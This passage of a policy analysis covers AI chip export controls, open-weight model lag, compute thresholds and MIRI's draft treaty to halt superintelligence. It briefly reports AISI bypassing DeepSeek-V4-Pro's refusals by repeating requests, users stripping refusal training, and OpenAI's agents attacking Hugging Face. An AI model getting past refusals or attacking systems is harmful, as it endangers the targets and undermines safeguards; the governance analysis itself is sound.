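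An operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting the work among several connected sites. A Chinese company also cannot avoid it simply by hiring a foreign firm to train its model, because the rule applies beyond the direct customer, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Unlike most chip export rules, this one covers some chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre needs a licence to start renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one.

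The rule's exemption for computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems could be hard to police. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. A company could say a cluster runs a video recommender and train a language model on it at night. The operator has to file a report to claim the exemption, but no one could verify the report without seeing the workload.

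The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government considers them likely routes for diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved parties. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American companies building in the first five countries are exempt if they report their shipments every month. So the current system sets no national caps and leaves most of the old tier two alone, but it applies to Chinese customers wherever they rent computing power.

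### A small agency and a large market

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for the job of administering chip export controls. Around 2024 it had a budget of roughly $190 million, fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers abroad, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia. It handled close to 40,000 licence applications a year for all kinds of goods. Any growth in the agency since then has been slower than growth in the chip market.

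Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, about 25 times the agency's annual budget. At $25,000 each, the price CSIS's figures imply, that would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly four tier-two allocations. American officials suspect the company of passing chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Singh reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism because his department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

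The November rule moves much of the checking onto sellers. An exporter must find out whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and if the data centre won't provide enough information, the government presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. This requires few resources from BIS and could work well against careless companies, but it is less useful against a customer that has set up a convincing front.

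Other governments could do some of the work too. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington can pressure less willing governments, since those that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

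Smuggled chips leave few direct records, so Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 ranges from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Investigators can check whether a suspicious buyer's data centres could hold all the chips it bought, as with Megaspeed. They can also start from finished models and ask which chips the developers used. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies may not export to China. Even if he is right, the developers could have rented those chips abroad, so the models alone are not evidence of smuggling.

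Location checks would help separate the two. The government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, but a tracker can only follow the box it is in. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would instead require location verification for exported chips. A trusted server could do this by sending a chip a coded message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this to confirm that a chip was not in Shanghai. The check would not show whether the chip's user was in Shanghai, so it would not replace the rule on renting.

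### Preserving a gap in a fast takeoff

In an eight-month takeoff, export controls would not slow an American leader and could only affect how far behind everyone else was. China's share of the world's AI compute was small at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips, and new factories could not raise it much within eight months. Controls from earlier years would therefore keep limiting China's compute during the takeoff even if BIS did nothing more.

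Exports shortly before a takeoff are hard to undo. If China received two million H200s in 2026, no licensing decision in 2027 could take them back. The chips could run a stolen model or support a Chinese lab's own automated research. IFP calculates that in place of each exported H200, Nvidia could have made newer B200s with 1.7 times the processing performance. The lost performance would matter more to an American lab short of chips than Nvidia's revenue from the sale.

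Rented chips give Washington more control in a crisis, since a cloud company can disconnect a customer much faster than a government can recover a shipment. Current policy therefore looks inconsistent, because it restricts large rentals abroad while allowing some sales to China. The best argument for the policy is that the rented chips are newer and more powerful than the H200. Washington would still need to act quickly. The 90-day transition period alone is more than a third of an eight-month takeoff, and Chinese companies were already trying to secure overseas capacity before the November rule came out.

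A large gap would make China less willing to join a pause in AI development, because a pause could fix its inferior position permanently.

### Wearing down in a slow takeoff

Over six years, companies would have time to design around the rules. The 2022 controls depended partly on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which matched the computational performance of its best chips but had slower connections. Chinese firms "bought them in droves", according to Hyperdimensional's *Diffusion Confusion*. The government tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia responded by making the H20. A slow takeoff also gives regulators time to correct such mistakes, but buyers keep the chips they bought in the meantime.

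Smuggled chips also accumulate. At the rate estimated for 2024 and 2025, smuggling would bring between 0.9 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents into China over six years. That would be a tiny share of the world total if the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, so smuggling at that rate would not keep a Chinese lab at the frontier. But even 300,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, smuggling could therefore defeat the controls even if it hardly affects which labs are at the frontier.

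Falling costs would increase the number of countries and companies that a control has to stop. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, the gap grows between the number who want the capability and the number that regulators are willing to allow. The caps in the Diffusion Framework did not address this beyond 2027, because BIS had not set allocations for later years. BIS would have had to set new ones for about 150 countries, each of which would already have lobbied against the old ones for several years.

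China's own chip industry is the most serious long-term threat to the controls. A slow takeoff gives Huawei and its suppliers more time to improve, and the controls guarantee them customers at home. If China eventually had chips to spare, a tier-two country that disliked American conditions could buy them, and Nvidia's 2025 warning would become much more convincing.

American policy may not last that long anyway. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government published limits on chip exports to most of the world, abandoned them, relaxed its controls on China and then restricted which chips Chinese companies could rent abroad. A foreign government planning a data centre, which takes years to build, would have had little idea which rules would apply when it opened.

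## Open-weight developers a few months behind the frontier

Chinese companies publish some of the world's most capable open-weight models despite American chip controls. Z.ai (Zhipu AI), Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi are among the leading developers, along with Mistral in France. Anyone can download their models, modify them and run them on private machines. A rule that applies only to frontier labs can therefore control a new ability only until one of these companies releases a model that has it. In most of the recent measurements, that delay is four to seven months.

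### How long the lag is

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index and measured the lag back to the last date when the closed frontier was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

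That test is generous, and the average lag rose to six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so by the stricter test it was already about five months behind at release. The average gap in ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to achieve.

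Even six months may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. Leading labs also keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

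Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured hacking ability separately. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for technically minded beginners and others for experts with over ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which it thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind.

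AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such simulations, and they contain no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The cyber lag may since have stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, was six to seven months behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American government test but was far behind the leading American models. The American partner in that test, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models in its own assessment. One likely reason is that two closed models,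 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded.

Open models are more competitive at ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A regulator therefore needs to know the lag for the specific danger it is worried about, and how much that lag varies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap ranged from four to 14 months, so a government that planned for the average could have been three months late.

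### Why followers need less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with far less compute stay close to the frontier.

Inventing better algorithms probably doesn't, on its own, help open-weight developers catch up. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to try risky ideas that could save compute, and DeepSeek's researchers have had some notable successes. But richer labs can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI also produced many of the most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models.

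Copying an AI advance takes fewer resources than developing it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months. But a copy still requires a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leading labs can also copy what open-weight developers publish.

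Followers gain most from distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, which needs relatively little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but calls its own evidence weak. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of the process.

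Distillation works less well for much smaller models. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in one hard mathematics test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. Epoch AI concludes that followers can make up for much of a tenfold shortage of compute, but probably not all of it.

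A follower can learn from a model's outputs only if the leader lets outsiders use the model. In a fast takeoff, the leading lab might keep its best systems for its own research, and the followers' lag could become much longer than four months. In a slow takeoff, the lab would need revenue to pay for several generations of chips, so it would probably keep selling access, and its rivals could keep learning from the outputs.

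### Powerful models below the thresholds

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, less than half the EU's threshold. Its estimate for o1, which it calls speculative, is about ten times as large. Other recent open-weight models show a similar pattern. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and includes two closed models for comparison.

| Model | Release | Capabilities Index score | Training compute (operations) |
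|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Not scored | 9.7 × 10^24 |

All four open models are below the EU's threshold, although a small error in the estimate for V4-Pro could put it above. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the compute. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison exaggerates the usual difference, but a rule based on training compute would still have covered Grok 4 and not Kimi K2.5. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, which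 would leave open-weight developers even further below it.

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. The next table shows how soon it would take only 10^25 if algorithms improved at each of three rates.

| Reduction in compute needed per year | Months until 10^25 is enough | Reduction over four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 1.4-fold |
| 6-fold | 15 | 1.8-fold |
| 16-fold | 10 | 2.5-fold |

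Epoch AI's estimates for language models range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so the threefold rate is near the middle of the range and the sixfold rate is slightly above it. The low end of the range would give 47 months and the high end 17 months. Forethought's assumption that software doubles every three months implies a 16-fold rate, but Forethought also counts improvements made after a model's main training run, so 16-fold is probably too high for training compute alone.

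Evidence from image recognition supports the lower rates. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites one study in which the compute needed for a given accuracy fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Another study, which ran to 2022, found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Language models may be improving at a different rate, and no single figure applies to every ability.

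Even the 16-fold rate is too slow to explain how quickly some followers catch up. Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the updated R1 matched its score with an eighth of the compute. At 16-fold a year, better algorithms would have halved the compute needed in that time, leaving a factor of about four unexplained. Distillation could account for much of that gap, as could inefficient training by Anthropic or a test that overstates R1's ability. A regulator who used average algorithmic progress to predict when an ability would spread could therefore predict a date more than a year too late.

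### Wider access and a further lead

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of rising efficiency. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The price and speed of chips determine how many operations that buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of its algorithms determines how well the resulting model performs:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

When chips or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvement also lets each developer achieve more with its existing budget, which they call the performance effect. An ability can therefore spread widely while the leading developer stays ahead.

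For illustration, suppose three developers can afford 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations. Their budgets stay fixed, and algorithms improve sixfold a year.

| | Today | After 15 months | After 31 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for a given ability | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Developers that can train it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Operations needed today to match the leader's new model | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

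Cheaper chips would shorten these intervals. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, as it did for AI chips until 2021, the cost in dollars would fall tenfold in about 13 months instead of 15. But leading developers have increased their budgets much faster than smaller ones, which widens the gap in performance.

The leader's advantage helps more against some dangers than others. A lab with a better model might find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. But a better model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone had designed with a weaker one. The advantage also disappears once further improvement stops mattering. Programs that read handwritten digits reached over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that smaller developers could catch up completely.

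The basic model assumes that everyone benefits from new algorithms at the same time. Pilz and colleagues point out that this is increasingly unrealistic because frontier labs publish less than they used to. In a software-driven takeoff, the assumption could fail almost entirely, since the leader would benefit from its discoveries immediately while everyone else waited for a leak or rediscovered them independently. A fast takeoff could therefore greatly increase the leader's advantage before the new abilities became more widely available. In a slow takeoff, the leader's advantage could grow while the new abilities spread.

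### What rules can do after release

A rule needs to reach only the developer before a model's weights are released, but afterwards it may have to reach everyone with a copy. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers or withdraw the model. AISI notes that open-weight developers permanently give up these powers when they publish the weights, and that users can often remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Even without removing that training, AISI could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times.

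Rules on compute still have some effect, because running thousands of copies takes many chips. But one copy may be enough to do damage, and it can be cheap to run. AISI estimates that, at current list prices, an attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier models of a year or less before. Once a model with the ability fits on such a card, a chip register or a rule for data centres could not detect its use.

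Once a model's weights are public, a compute rule can no longer prevent people from having the model's capabilities, but it can still limit large-scale use. Earlier restrictions may also have delayed the release long enough for potential victims to prepare.

A rule on releases would at first apply to perhaps ten companies, but most of the leading ones are in China, and the US government has no direct power to stop them from publishing their models. American policymakers have also focused less on open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says a voluntary White House cyber-risk review scheme covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far.

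Companies can change the lag by deciding whether to release their weights. Meta championed open weights before moving towards closed models, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu moved towards open weights after DeepSeek's success. If three or four Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, open models might fall much further behind without any new rule, but the companies' own abilities would be unchanged. The four-month figure is therefore a better guide to what the public can obtain than to how many developers are near the frontier.

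### Adaptation, resilience or nonproliferation

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect controls on developers to become less practical as the number of developers grows. By 2024, four years after GPT-3, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 used. Bernardi and colleagues think a rule for the developers closest to the frontier may remain workable, but they want governments to prepare for the AI abilities that spread despite it.

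They treat harm as a chain of events that society can interrupt at several points. If terrorists plan to use AI to attack a power grid, governments can make the attempt harder or riskier, for example by detecting intruders sooner and agreeing to prosecute them across borders. Grid operators can use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so that fewer attacks succeed. Hospitals can install backup power, so that a successful attack kills fewer people. Bernardi and colleagues also ask labs to release new models in stages, which gives defenders more time.

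Whether four to seven months is enough depends on what has to change. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Firefox's developers could reduce that risk by shipping updates sooner, a change that should take weeks. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known.

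Staged release can give defenders more time to prepare. If a lab gave security teams a model two months before selling it, and open-weight developers matched it six months after sales began, defenders would have eight months. That could help considerably in a slow takeoff. In an eight-month takeoff, the leader would finish before that time was up, and defenders would face much stronger systems than the one they had prepared for.

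In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience over restriction. They argue that governments would struggle to keep AI in a few hands, and that trying to do so would make society depend on a few controls that could fail. The measured lag supports their first point, since Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the frontier despite years of chip controls. Open models can also help defenders directly, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents.

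Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. That slowness is reassuring for the economy but bad for resilience, because hospitals and power companies also adapt slowly, and criminal groups don't have to wait for them. The Next Web reports that one critic of open releases makes the same point, saying a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

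In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation. They want to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. These measures would do little about a company that publishes its own weights. They could still lengthen open-weight developers' lag behind the frontier, particularly if labs also made it harder for rivals to train on their models' outputs.

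Suppose such measures doubled the lag from four months to eight. In an eight-month takeoff, open-weight developers would start their own takeoff only as the leader finished, so a temporary restriction could cover the whole dangerous period. In a six-year takeoff, each new ability would still become public, but four months later than it would have otherwise. That delay would help if defenders were close to ready, but would make little difference if they needed years.

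The case for nonproliferation is strongest for abilities that no realistic preparation could make safe, such as designing a pathogen for which no vaccine exists. Pilz and colleagues generally favour using the time before an ability spreads to build defences, but want governments to be ready to restrict abilities that give attackers a lasting advantage. Delaying the spread of these abilities by a few months would not be enough. Governments would have to stop every capable developer from training a model that has them, and a fixed legal ceiling on training compute would not do that for long. At the rates above, a model that needs ten times the permitted compute today could be trained within the limit after 10 to 25 months.

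## A proposed treaty covering every large chip cluster

A legal ceiling on training compute would stay effective for longer if governments also stopped research into training equally capable models with less compute. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would do both worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have.

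The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the treaty would regulate training, chips and research instead.

### The limits on training

The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states' threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the treaty's limit. A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either country could refuse. The developer would have to show the inspectors its code and training data and use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

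Existing models are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty would not try to stop people using them, but it would forbid training them further with more than 10^23 operations. An international technical body could permit larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

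### Registering every cluster above 16 chips

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. States would therefore have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. The treaty would therefore extend to universities, start-ups and military data centres in every member state, whereas a rule for the five leading labs and their main outside suppliers would cover nine companies.

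Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would usually stay where they are and be open to inspectors, while owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

To find the chips, governments would start with mandatory declarations and compare them with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Satellites can identify sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents by their heat and electrical equipment. Smaller clusters leave fewer signs, so officials would depend more on interviews, whistleblowers and investigations of the black market.

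The draft gives states 120 days to register and consolidate their clusters, but Scher and colleagues expect officials to need about two years to find all the small clusters. The table compares their timetable with the time a cluster of each size would take to reach the training limits if its chips ran at half their rated speed for 8-bit operations.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Officials should have found it by | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
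|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 7.3 days | 731 days |

At its full rated speed, an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 such operations a second. Sixteen running at half speed perform 1.58 × 10^16 a second, so they need 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach 10^24. The deadlines closely match these times, so officials would find a cluster of each size in the table at about the time it could finish a banned run that began on the first day. A site with 100,000 chips could finish in under three hours, but it would be the easiest to find.

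Running the chips at half their rated speed is a demanding assumption. The same 16 chips would need eight years if they used 16-bit operations and ran at a quarter of the rated speed.

The long training time is a safety margin. Small laboratories can own chips without inspections because a banned run on those chips would take impractically long, and officials might notice a run that lasted two years. The ceiling includes another margin because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. MIRI also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and better algorithms would by then allow a run of 10^24 operations to produce a more capable system.

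MIRI concedes that officials probably couldn't monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably. A few overlooked university clusters would matter much less than one large hidden site. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If officials missed 1% of those chips and someone connected them into one cluster, it could perform 10^26 operations in about six days. The treaty would therefore need to cover almost all large clusters, but could still work if it missed some small ones.

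### Why the draft restricts research as well

Chip limits alone would not work for long. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about one after two and a half. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

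A sudden advance would be more dangerous because it might give no warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design used in modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

The draft would therefore ban or closely monitor research into more capable general-purpose AI, cheaper training, better AI chips, and methods that would make the treaty harder to verify. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) leaves open exactly which research a treaty should restrict. The boundary would be hard to draw, since a training method invented for drug discovery might also work for language models.

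Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview these people, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. That seems feasible for 5,000 people, but less so for the roughly 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences. A ban on human research would also achieve less if AI systems could do the work themselves. This problem has grown since MIRI published the draft. By August 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research.

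### How much time each halt would buy

Scher and colleagues argue for global coverage because developers who kept going could catch up with those who stopped. If the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also halted, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years.

The table applies these estimates to a takeoff. It assumes that the halting countries stop just as the takeoff begins, and that the next developer in line later has a takeoff of the same length.

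| Who halts | Time bought | End of an eight-month takeoff | End of a six-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Month 8 | Month 72 |
| United States | About 6 months | Month 14 | Month 78 |
| United States and China | About 2 years | Month 32 | Month 96 |
| Every country | As long as enforcement works | No fixed date | No fixed date |

If America halted, a follower six months behind might need more than six months to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so its progress slows. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from learning from the leader, and it needs 12 months to catch up. However, Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project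 and fitted the model to them, so the model explains how catching up could take twice as long as the original lag but isn't evidence that it would.

Even two years would be too short for MIRI's purpose. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger but still not be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence. They also consider the success rate of nuclear nonproliferation too low a standard. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons without causing a global catastrophe, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone.

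The case for including every country depends heavily on that premise. An agreement between the United States and China could reasonably satisfy someone who expected safety research to succeed within two years, or someone who mainly feared a war between the two countries.

### States that stay outside

MIRI would first try to make membership attractive. Members could own AI chips under supervision and use the coalition's clusters for approved purposes. MIRI says richer members should give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs, because monitoring would be expensive for a small economy.

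A country that refused to join could expect members to deny it AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members would also need permission to sell it processors made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including many that have nothing to do with AI. They could ban its AI services, impose sanctions and refuse visas to its citizens. They could not let their researchers do banned work in that country. Under the current draft, people in non-member states could still rent monitored chips inside the coalition, though members could end this access.

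MIRI thinks that if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips. This is plausible because so few companies control the supply chain. The outsider's existing chips would wear out, but they could remain useful for several years, so MIRI considers it vital to recruit every country that already has a very large number of AI chips.

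The draft treaty would let members use force against members and non-members alike, but except in an emergency they would first have to try measures such as sanctions. They could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centre if they had credible evidence that it aimed to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. They would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what would make them stop, and stop once the danger had passed. They could not use an attack as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.

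A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but only by giving up or disabling its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make it harder for a state to join, acquire chips and then withdraw to use them. They might also discourage a cautious government from joining.

### The risks of war and abuse

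MIRI argues for writing rules about force because frightened governments might attack one another's data centres anyway. It says inspections and a procedure for disputes would give them alternatives, and public limits might contain an attack. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples support the claim that states will act without a treaty. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in a country that has them would be far more dangerous.

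Members would agree not to retaliate against a justified attack, but non-members would not have promised this. Mistakes are also likely, since an attacker may have to infer what a data centre is doing from incomplete intelligence. The draft gives an accused member five days to explain itself. In a fast takeoff, a government that believed a rival was days from superintelligence might not wait that long.

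Power within the coalition would be very uneven. The United States and China would initially make up its executive council and would have to agree on every decision. Together they could amend the treaty for all members. Either could block a short-notice inspection of its own territory, or a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Each could still watch the other through its own intelligence services and its full access to the inspectors' information. A small state accused by both would have little protection. Adding more countries to the council would make it fairer but could slow its decisions.

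Governments could also abuse these powers at home, since a register of chips and researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and want governments to keep the powers narrow and use them openly. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a serious danger if superintelligence is close and someone can control it, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for years before the surveillance protected them from anything.

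### Thresholds that may be too low or too high

A reader of MIRI's explanation on the forum LessWrong warned that politicians would resist a ceiling so far below existing legal thresholds. The cluster limit can also look too strict, because 16 H100s running at the speed assumed above would need more than 900 years to match the estimated training compute of Grok-3.

MIRI replies that it would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but that developers discover a model's abilities only after training it. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible choice is to brake. The treaty's technical body could change the thresholds later, though the United States or China could veto the change. In an emergency, the body's director could change them immediately for 30 days.

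The thresholds could also be too high. Another reader thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 operations, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day, and no chip register could prevent that. MIRI is therefore betting that 10^24 operations are too few for superintelligence, at least with the algorithms that exist when the treaty begins.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who helped write the draft treaty, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the highest rate, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to one in about eight months. Developers might also learn to spread training over many small clusters, so Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed.

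He also pays more attention to models that have already been trained. The original draft allowed people to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If a model can automate AI research, limiting new training runs is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to check what the trained model was doing, even on small clusters, since a model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

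Even if a government deleted the model, it could not prove to other governments that it had destroyed every copy. Barnett therefore argues that governments should stop before anyone trains such a system. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a version of the draft under the same title in July. They still think the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but they warn that new abilities or training methods could weaken it.

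### Keeping a halt in place

An agreement can become less stable over time even if everyone obeys it. In Gan's model, the world's compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause. A country that secretly resumed development would therefore reach the old frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause needs less than six months after two years.

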